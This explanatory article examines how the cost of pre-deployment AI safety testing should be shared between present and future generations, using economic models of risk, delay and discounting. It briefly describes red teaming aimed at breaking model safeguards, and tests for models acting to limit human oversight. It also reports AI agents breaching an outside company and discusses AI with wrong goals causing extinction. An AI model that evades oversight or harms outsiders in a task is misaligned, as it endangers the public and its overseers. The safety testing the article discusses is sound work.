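# Who should pay for AI safety research that benefits future generations

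## What is the cost-sharing problem?

Pre-deployment safety testing means checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it, and doing the research that makes these checks possible. Developers and governments pay for this work now, but much of the benefit may go to people who are still children or not yet born. The cost-sharing problem is how to divide the cost between the generations that benefit, when only the present one can pay at the start.

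Testers check, for instance, whether a system can help someone make a chemical weapon, break into computers or act on its own in ways that limit human oversight. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, describes four methods. Testers ask the model questions and use software to grade the answers. They give the model tools and set it long tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards. In human uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as an internet search. Passing all four does not certify a system as safe, and AISI considered the science too young for such a certificate. Much of the testing still happens inside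 the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026.

### What testing costs

The first expense is skilled staff. Under AISI's scheme, a light, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks, including the time staff spend checking and writing up the results. Full expert red teaming can take several weeks, so AISI planned to reserve it for systems that had made a large jump in ability or had done something worrying in a less intensive test. Outside evaluators bring a fresh perspective, but they also take up the developer's staff time, which their invoices don't include. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that employees have to oversee the visitors and build safeguards to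 stop trade secrets from leaking. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in late 2026, it promised them source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Computing power is another cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over a demanding set of software tasks at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives about $40,000 for testing nine models on nine sets of tasks, and roughly $320,000 if testers repeat every run eight times to get reliable figures. Most of these tasks measure general ability rather than danger, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of safety testing. They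 are also small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that the article gives for training a leading model. The costs are harder for outside testers to bear. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, left one model out of one test because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

Testers who economise on computing power risk missing the abilities they are looking for. In 2026 AISI gave models increasingly large budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and reported the results in *More compute, more capability*. For around 8% of its narrow hacking tasks, models succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. On one long simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, every model failed until it had at least 30 million. A tester who stopped earlier would have wrongly concluded that the models could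 not do these tasks. But better methods can reduce the computing needed. *Optimal stopping* describes an AISI tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs.

The third cost is delay. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of two Claude models, made by Anthropic, had one week. More time allows testers to design new tests and rerun failed ones, but it may push back the release. The developer then loses income, and its would-be customers wait longer for whatever good the system would have done them. Any cost-sharing scheme will struggle to cover the customers' loss, because a loan can replace a company's lost income but not the month a patient spent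 without a useful medical tool.

### Why the payer gets only part of the benefit

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that produced it. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the harm fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran them. Testing that prevents such a breach produces a positive externality, because it benefits an outsider at the developer's expense.

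Part of what testing produces is also a public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Eradicating a disease, for example, protects everyone, including people who contributed nothing. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety for this reason. The company that does the work bears the costs, while the benefits spread to rivals, foreign countries and the public, each of which can wait for somebody else to pay.

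The benefit of safety research spreads most plainly through copying. AISI gives away its testing software and has no less of it after a laboratory downloads a copy. Blomquist and colleagues class the inputs to research, such as computing power, funding and talent, as ordinary scarce goods, because a chip or a specialist busy with one test is unavailable for another. Test results could be shared as software is, but according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, hardly anyone publishes them in detail in a form that others can reuse, so developers, academics and auditors keep paying for the same runs.

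Safety knowledge can also outlast the people who paid for it, though some of it ages quickly. Scale AI built a test of 600 chemistry questions with the US government's testing centre and kept the questions private. An executive of the company explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely. A good test therefore loses value as it spreads, which is almost the opposite of how a public good should behave. A result for one model is also of limited use once a successor replaces that model. Most of the lasting knowledge is in the methods and the understanding behind them. The longest-lasting benefit comes from preventing a disaster, which helps everyone who comes later.

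A developer that pays for safety testing still benefits from it, because it learns where its safeguards are weak and customers gain a reason to trust its product. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires. A developer can be expected to keep testing until more tests would cost it more than they return. The shortfall is in the testing beyond that point, which would be worth its cost to the world but not to the company.

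Economists call something an intergenerational public good when one generation pays for it and later generations can enjoy it without being excluded. In *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, the economist Rangel (2003) uses pure science as an example and asks why markets handle some long-lived investments well and others badly. Shareholders willingly spend on profits that will come after they have sold out, because expected profits raise the price of their shares today. Funders of pure science get nothing comparable to sell. Later generations benefit whether or not they pay, and they cannot sign a contract to pay before they exist. Rangel was not writing about AI, but the same contrast applies to the benefits of testing. A developer's present owners have a reason to pay for the protection of its future profits, which can raise its share price, but the share price does not reflect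 the protection of strangers fifty years from now.

### An example with three generations

Economists usually study such cases with overlapping generations models, in which each generation is young while the previous one is old, so goods can pass between them. For example, a worker might support her retired parents and later rely on her own children. HET Website's *Overlapping Generations* explains that even when markets work well, a government can sometimes improve on the outcome in these models.

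In an invented example with three generations, A, B and C, generation A pays 100 units for safety testing. The results are worth 30 units to A, 70 to B and 200 to C. B overlaps with both A and C, but A and C never overlap. In Rangel's model, by contrast, life has three stages, so the oldest and youngest generations do share a period. The example leaves out interest at first, so a unit counts the same whenever it arrives.

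| Generation | Benefit | Cost if A pays alone | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 100 | −70 |
| B | 70 | 0 | +70 |
| C | 200 | 0 | +200 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | +200 |

The testing is worth doing, since it costs 100 units and yields 300. A selfish generation A would still refuse, because it would end up 70 units worse off. Generations A and B together gain exactly what the testing costs, so the surplus of 200 goes to people A will never meet.

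A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, such as a sale that both buyer and seller want. Testing is not a Pareto improvement if A pays for all of it, because A ends up worse off. But the surplus is large enough that some division of the cost would make all three generations better off. Whether people who never meet could agree on such a division is a problem for bargaining theory.

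Whether there is a problem depends on how much A itself benefits. Economists call an actor "privileged" when it gains enough from a public good to pay for it regardless of what others do, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes be in this position over AI safety. If the testing were worth 130 units to A instead of 30, A would pay for it, and later generations would benefit for free. The example also treats A as a single payer, but a real generation consists of companies, taxpayers and users in many countries, who can disagree about how to split the 100 units among themselves, even without considering B or C.

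### Three questions that often run together

"Who should pay for safety testing?" can mean several things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

How much to spend depends on the costs and benefits to everyone. Suppose that a further round of testing costs 10 units and brings benefits of 4 to A and 15 to later generations. The testing is worth doing because the total benefit of 19 exceeds the cost, but A would skip it if A considered only its own return. This calculation doesn't determine who should pay the 10 units.

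Pre-deployment testing has to happen before release, so the people alive then must advance the money, supply the engineers and chips, and accept the delay. In the example, that means A, perhaps with some help from a young B.

The people who bear a cost are those who end up with less than they would otherwise have had, and they need not be the people who made the payment. In *Public debt and intergenerational ethics*, Rendall (2021) argues that a generation that must act against climate change is not therefore obliged to bear the whole cost. He compares this to a justified war. The people alive at the time have to fight it, but governments borrow so that later taxpayers, who also benefit from the victory, share the expense.

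Merging the questions leads to two mistakes. Some people conclude that because A must act, A must also bear the cost. Others feel that this would be unfair to A and conclude that the world should do less testing, but any unfairness is a reason to divide the cost differently.

### A theory built for climate change

Most of the thinking on these questions comes from the study of climate change, where the same problem arises with both emissions and research. Greenhouse gases are an externality that mostly harms future people. Research into clean technology is a public good, and Rendall notes that the world buys too little of it. The economist Duncan Foley and the philosopher John Broome proposed that the present generation cut its emissions and pass the cost forward through public debt, so that nobody in any generation has to lose. *Provision of a Public Good with Altruistic Overlapping Generations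 and Many Tribes* (2012) models the climate as a long-lived public good whose protection depends both on how much people care about their descendants and on how well separate groups cooperate at any one time. AI safety plausibly depends on both factors too. However, there seems to be no developed proposal to finance AI safety testing by debt between generations, and Rendall, Foley and Broome did not extend their arguments to AI.

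Safety testing is more like clean-technology research, since both produce knowledge that others can copy. But AI differs from climate change in timing. Its harms and benefits may arrive within decades, and the breach of Hugging Face shows that some harms to outsiders have already occurred. The sooner the benefits come, the more of them go to people now alive, and the less A needs others to contribute.

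The worst outcome also differs, at least in degree. Rendall expects later generations to be richer than the present one, and so able to carry some debt, if the world avoids ecological catastrophe. He accepts that extreme warming could kill billions. The corresponding fear with AI is an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. That might leave no taxpayers, so A could count on repayment from C only if the catastrophe were avoided.

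## How much of the benefit goes to people alive today?

Generation A's gain of 30 units from testing was an invented number. The real gain to people alive today depends largely on how much testing lowers their own chance of dying in a catastrophe. Even if their share of the total benefit is tiny, it could cover the whole cost of testing.

### The price of a 1% risk

Economists estimate gains of this kind from what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. In the United States, researchers mostly infer it from how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work.

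In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. The spending can be spread over more than one year, since it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be justified, without counting any benefit to people not yet born.

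Jones compares the result with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, which lowered gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total yearly output, by nearly 4%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least as high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

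### From a price to a budget

Knowing what it is worth to remove a risk does not tell anyone how much to spend, because money may remove only part of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which one representative person divides her income *y* between consumption and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

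u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × V

The first term is the satisfaction she gets from consumption now. V is the value of her life after the danger has passed, β discounts it because it comes later, and 1 − δ(*x*) is her chance of living to enjoy it. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does her as much good in safety as it would in consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

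*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more, and *v* is the value of her remaining life divided by her annual consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

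To get his full results, Jones has to assume how much spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, bringing it down to 0.75%. Jones has no data behind these numbers, so he varies them widely.

| Assumptions in Jones's model | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
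|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Modest concern for future generations | 29.5% |

In the last row, Jones adds as many future people as are alive now. He values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average living American, who is about 40, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. This triples what is at stake and nearly doubles the best level of spending.

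Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the modest concern for future people, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15%.

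The spending shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting assumption that a life is worth $10 million. Someone who gives up 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years pays about $134,000. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, which is worth $50,000 to her at that value. The mismatch seems to come from the units of time. Jones counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but measures the value of her life in single years of consumption, which understates her sacrifice about tenfold. If everything is measured in ten-year units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations would have the same flaw. Jones labelled this January 2025 version preliminary.

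His case for self-interested spending survives in a weaker form. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP on safety cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or $34 million per life saved, which is more than an agency that values a life at $10 million would pay. If the spending were two or three times as effective, some of it would again be worthwhile. The short formula with the same correction gives 0.18% of GDP, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States, while the test runs described earlier cost thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars. People alive today may therefore have good reason to pay for far more testing than they now get, though probably not to spend a sixth of GDP on safety.

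The person in Jones's model is also selfish only in a limited sense. She ignores people not yet born, but she assumes that everyone else spends as much as she does. If she alone spent $13,000, the risk would hardly change.

### A government programme with a price tag

Governments can make everyone contribute. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider which preventive measures the US government should fund. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. These estimates imply that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

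Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would reduce the danger, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
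- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade and loses 7% of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit is worth about $517 billion, which is more than the package costs even if nobody else is counted. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

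The 80% figure counts only people who would be alive when the catastrophe struck, and the other 20% of the benefit goes mostly to children born in the meantime. It leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Someone who counts those lives could say that nearly all the benefit goes to later people and still agree that the benefit to people alive today is worth what they pay.

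The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claiming that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious figures, that $10 billion is worth spending for living Americans alone if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 50,000. Anyone who gives Ord's 10% estimate even moderate weight will find it hard to argue that a decade of testing and research could not achieve that.

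Shulman and Thornley argue that concern for future people adds little to the case for spending, at least at first. Work on AI safety is among the best ways to protect humanity's long-term future, and it is also a cheap way to save people alive today, so a government that cared only about its present citizens would fund most of it anyway. Further projects tend to be less effective. They also overlap, since a measure that stops most dangerous outbreaks leaves fewer for the next measure to prevent. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would still fund these projects, and would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to do so. Shulman and Thornley think voters would vote it out.

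Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still leave out the projects that Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, for example, would do almost nothing for the average person alive today, but it might save humanity's entire future. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund such projects only as far as living citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

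### A planner who counts the whole future

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at much larger sums. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If AI then takes over the main decisions in the economy, growth might rise from 1.75% to 30% a year, but the AI might also have the wrong goals and wipe out humanity.

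Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption the planner would have people give up, every year forever, to guarantee that AI development goes well if it cannot be stopped. The planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance that the AI's goals go wrong and cause extinction after 50 years, the planner would still give up about a quarter. For these smaller risks, the share was at least 10% across all the growth and discount rates they tried.

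These results depend on the assumption that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. Growiec and Prettner think it more realistic that welfare levels off. The planner would then give up almost everything to avoid extinction, because more wealth can add little to a life that is already good. In return for faster growth, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if welfare can rise without limit, but at most 0.28% if it levels off moderately.

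The planner's answers give the most that perfect safety would be worth, but the model doesn't include how much safety a given amount of research or testing would produce. The planner also adds up welfare over an endless future, so the answers combine the interests of people alive today with those of everyone who comes later. A generation that cared only about itself would pay less, but the model cannot show how much less. Growiec and Prettner give good reason to think that safety research gets too little money, but they don't show that people alive today could recover the cost themselves.

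### What delay costs the living

For people who are old or ill, the delay from safety testing may matter more than the money spent on it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, roughly an AI that far surpasses human abilities. He explicitly considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

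Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He estimates that the average person has 40 years left without it. Superintelligence might let people permanently keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

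Few people face that choice, since it is also possible to wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the risk shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting makes sense as long as it lowers the danger from AI by more than it adds in ordinary deaths. If *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch and *r* the speed at which the risk falls, the best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to

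(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. The average person, with 40 years left to live, should then wait a little over three years and launch when the risk is about 10%. Bostrom's basic model uses only this average, but the same formula works for other life expectancies.

| Years of life left without superintelligence | Risk at which launching becomes best | Best delay from a starting risk of 20% |
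|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | none |
| 40 | 10% | 3.2 years |
| 60 | 7% | 4.9 years |

An 80-year-old has less to gain from a long testing period than her granddaughter does. Bostrom expects people who are sick, poor or unhappy to want an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose. Extra concern for the worst-off would then be a reason to hurry. He grants that many grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but some young people would want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He guesses that these two effects roughly cancel out.

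Testing can still benefit people alive today. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and in many of his scenarios the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at that point. He also models a developer testing a system whose initial risk is unknown and takes one of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the developer runs another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. On average, people live longer and better with the tests, which sometimes lead to an earlier launch. But all this assumes that the developer will delay the launch after a failed test.

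### How far to trust the case for speed

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3% a year, his equations give a limit of about 44%. He recognises that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, and when he allows for this caution, the best delays get longer.

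The risk may also not fall on schedule. Bostrom sets out to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard disaster as almost certain and want governments to ban advanced AI. Bostrom's model does not refute them, because the best choice in it is never to launch if the risk starts extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing.

Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse a risk above 0.28%, which seems to contradict Bostrom outright. Much of the gap comes from what extinction would destroy in each model. The planner acts for a humanity that will survive and grow richer without superintelligence, so extinction destroys a long and valuable future. Bostrom's model is about existing people, nearly all of whom will be dead within a century anyway. Superintelligence also brings them centuries of healthy life, while the planner gets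 only extra consumption, which soon loses its value.

Leaving out future people matters most for the cost-sharing problem. Bostrom notes that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and all possible future generations count. He also warns that his results alone do not support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects.

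### Where self-interest runs out

A good deal of testing is worth its cost to the people who pay for it. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the benefit to living Americans alone justifies spending the first few billion dollars. Even in Bostrom's models, which give living people strong reasons to hurry, a pause of some months for tests is often best for them. If the world does less than that, it is because living people are each waiting for someone else to pay. Future generations also benefit from this work, but they owe nothing for it because the present generation should do it for its own benefit.

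Beyond that point, the interests of people alive today differ from those of people born later. The average person in Bostrom's model launches when the risk has fallen to about 10%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, but about the same share of people now alive would die of other causes during that year. They would at best break even on the extra year and lose from each year after that. The wait is nearly all gain for people born later, who lose little from the delay and are more likely to have a world to be born into. A similar conflict arises over spending on refuges, and on any testing that would cost people alive today more than they got back.

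Even for this additional safety, the present generation needs help only with the part of the cost that exceeds its own benefit. The further round of testing cost 10 units and was worth 4 to A, so later generations would have to cover only the other 6. If people in A care enough about their descendants to give 2 units freely, later generations' share falls to 4.

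## How should benefits to later generations be discounted?

In the example with three generations, a unit of benefit counted the same whenever it arrived, but governments rarely calculate that way. When officials weigh a cost today against a benefit in 50 years, they reduce the value of the benefit by some percentage for every year of waiting. Economists call this percentage the social discount rate. The reduction compounds like interest, so a small difference in the rate greatly changes the value given to a benefit a century away.

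Suppose that safety testing today brings a benefit worth $1 trillion 100 years from now. The table shows the most it would be worth spending now to secure that benefit.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion |

Someone who uses the lowest of these rates should be willing to spend over 200 times as much as someone who uses the highest.

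### The Ramsey rule

Most economists start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the theory behind it in 1928:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the social discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The letter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much good out of the dollar. The remaining term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. (Jones used the same two Greek letters for other things.)

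The term η*g* discounts goods because later people are likely to be richer. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people will be about 4.4 times as rich in 100 years. With η at 1.25, an extra dollar will then do about a sixth as much good as it does now, so $1 trillion in benefits to people then is worth about $155 billion today. Everyone's welfare still counts equally. A charity reasons the same way when it prefers to give $100 to a poor family rather than a rich one. If later generations were poorer, *g* would be negative, and a dollar for them would do more good than a dollar now.

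A positive δ discounts their welfare as well. At 0.5% a year, the welfare of someone alive in 100 years counts about 61% as much as the same welfare today, and the value of the $1 trillion falls further, to $94 billion. Growth accounts for most of the discount in this example, but economists and philosophers argue most about δ.

### Does welfare matter less because it comes later?

Ramsey thought δ should be zero, as did the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) trace this view to utilitarianism, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit reached the same conclusion in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), and he and the economist Tyler Cowen later argued against pure time preference. On this view, the date of someone's suffering is no better a reason to ignore it than the place.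 Because discounting compounds, even a δ of 1% would make one death today count for more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years.

A forecaster can give a doubtful benefit a low probability without assuming that the benefit would matter less if it came. This accounts for the uncertainty about the future that people often cite when they defend discounting.

Cowen (2001), in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*, argues that the rate of pure time preference must be the same within a life as between generations, because different rates lead to strange results. Suppose we discount welfare by 3% for each year after a person's birth but don't discount between generations. In 2080, sparing a 60-year-old a day of pain would then count for about a sixth as much as sparing a newborn the same pain.

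A single positive rate is also hard to defend because generations overlap. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that pure time preference also discriminates against young people who are alive today. At 3% a year, the welfare of a woman born 25 years after her mother counts for less than half as much as her mother's did at the same age. Few people who accept discounting the welfare of distant strangers would accept discounting a daughter's welfare relative to her mother's.

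The most common argument for a positive δ is that people discount the future, and a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. Models of whole economies typically use about 5%. But at 33% a year, $1 trillion in a century is worth about 40 cents today, so observed impatience alone can hardly settle the choice of δ. Also, someone who spends her savings early mainly harms her own later self, while a government that discounts the future affects people not yet born, who have no say in today's markets.

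Market returns matter when a government chooses between investments, even if later people's welfare counts fully. If $1 billion in ordinary investments would leave later people better off than $1 billion of safety testing, they would prefer the ordinary investments. But they would benefit only if somebody invests the money and passes it on. An investment fund also cannot compensate people who never live because of an existential catastrophe.

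A second argument appeals to special obligations. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and perhaps a generation may put its near descendants before remote ones. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that most moral philosophers favour a δ of zero because they overlook reasons of this kind. Parfit had raised two objections. First, partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms, since a father may buy toys for his own child rather than a stranger's but may not injure the stranger's child. Second, partiality does not justify a discount that keeps growing at a constant rate, because at some distance descendants are strangers, and a stranger in 2300 has no weaker claim than one in 2200. Mogensen nevertheless defends the argument when it is applied to projects that people pay for by consuming less.

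The objection about grave harms matters for AI. A developer who releases a dangerous system without testing it harms the people it kills in 2060, which is worse than failing to do them a favour. Partiality is a poor excuse for skipping the test, but it is a more plausible reason for a taxpayer to limit what she pays for research that protects distant people from other people's mistakes.

The third argument is that a δ of zero requires too much of people alive today. If humanity lasts for millions of years, a tiny improvement in every later year adds up to more than almost any loss today, so people now might have to accept poverty for the sake of later generations. Economic growth reduces this demand, because η*g* lowers the value of goods that go to richer people. A high η also means that impoverishing anyone now counts as a large loss of welfare. A government could instead directly limit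 the share of income any generation must give up, while still giving later people's welfare its full weight. Sharing the cost between generations would also reduce the demand. Given these alternatives, pure time preference looks like a crude way to protect the present and a weak account of how much later people matter.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

The best-known dispute over the rate was about climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, gave later generations' welfare almost the same weight as the present generation's and used a central discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an American economist, based his rate on the returns people actually get from investments. Drupp and colleagues put his long-term rate at 4.5%.

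At Stern's rate, preventing $1 trillion of climate damage in 100 years is worth $249 billion today. At Nordhaus's rate, it is worth about $12 billion. If the damage is 150 years away, Stern's figure is about 90 times Nordhaus's. A government that followed Stern would therefore cut emissions much faster. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) notes that both economists thought the present generation should consume somewhat less than it otherwise would. In Stern's case, people would give up perhaps 2% of their income to make the world much richer in 150 years.

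Stern and Nordhaus disagreed partly about what a discount rate is for. Someone working out what the present owes the future has to choose δ and η on ethical grounds, while someone comparing a project with other investments can use market returns. When Drupp and colleagues asked experts how to weight the two approaches, the average answer was 62% for ethics and 38% for forecast returns.

Their survey, begun in 2014, went to 627 academics who had published on the subject in leading journals, and 185 gave figures. They recommended rates for an international organisation to use for a public project whose effects last more than a century. The recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, and over three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. The experts therefore agreed much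 more on the overall rate than on the ethics behind it.

Most of them also recommended a rate that differed from the one the Ramsey rule would give with their own figures. The simple rule assumes that growth is known in advance and leaves out, for instance, nature becoming scarcer and so more valuable. The median of 2% is a reasonable starting point for safety research, and at that rate the $1 trillion is worth about $138 billion. However, the median summarizes opinions from before the recent advances in AI.

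### What governments use

In the United States, the discount rate has changed with the president. Federal guidance from 2003 required agencies to assess new regulations at both 3% and 7%. In 2023, the Biden administration replaced these rates with 2%, falling to 1.1% for the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. President Trump reinstated the 2003 guidance early in 2025, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses 7% to add up the costs and savings of the president's deregulation programme, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

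Public spending has separate guidance, Circular A-94. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 version and restored the 1992 version, whose standard rate is 7%. The White House budget office, which Vought directs, also publishes rates based on government borrowing costs (OMB, 2026). These rates range from 3.4% to 4.1% before adjusting for inflation, and agencies use them for narrower questions, such as whether to lease or buy a building.

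Britain has used a version of the Ramsey rule since 2003. Its old rate of 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth (with η at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a new review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) left δ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and lowered *g* to 1.5%. They also subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of a severe economic disaster is a reason to save more. The result was 1.875%, which they adjusted to 2% after looking at bond yields, foreign guidance and expert opinion. They then added 1% for risk, since ordinary public projects tend to yield the most when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

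The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would lower its discount rate to encourage investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The new headline rate is 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate for later years, 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76, because long-run growth is uncertain. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, $1 trillion in 100 years is worth either $370 billion or $7.6 billion today, which averages to $189 billion. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same value, and that is lower than the 3% average of the two rates. On Freeman and Groom's schedule, the same $1 trillion is worth about $78 billion, compared with $51 billion on HM Treasury's old schedule.

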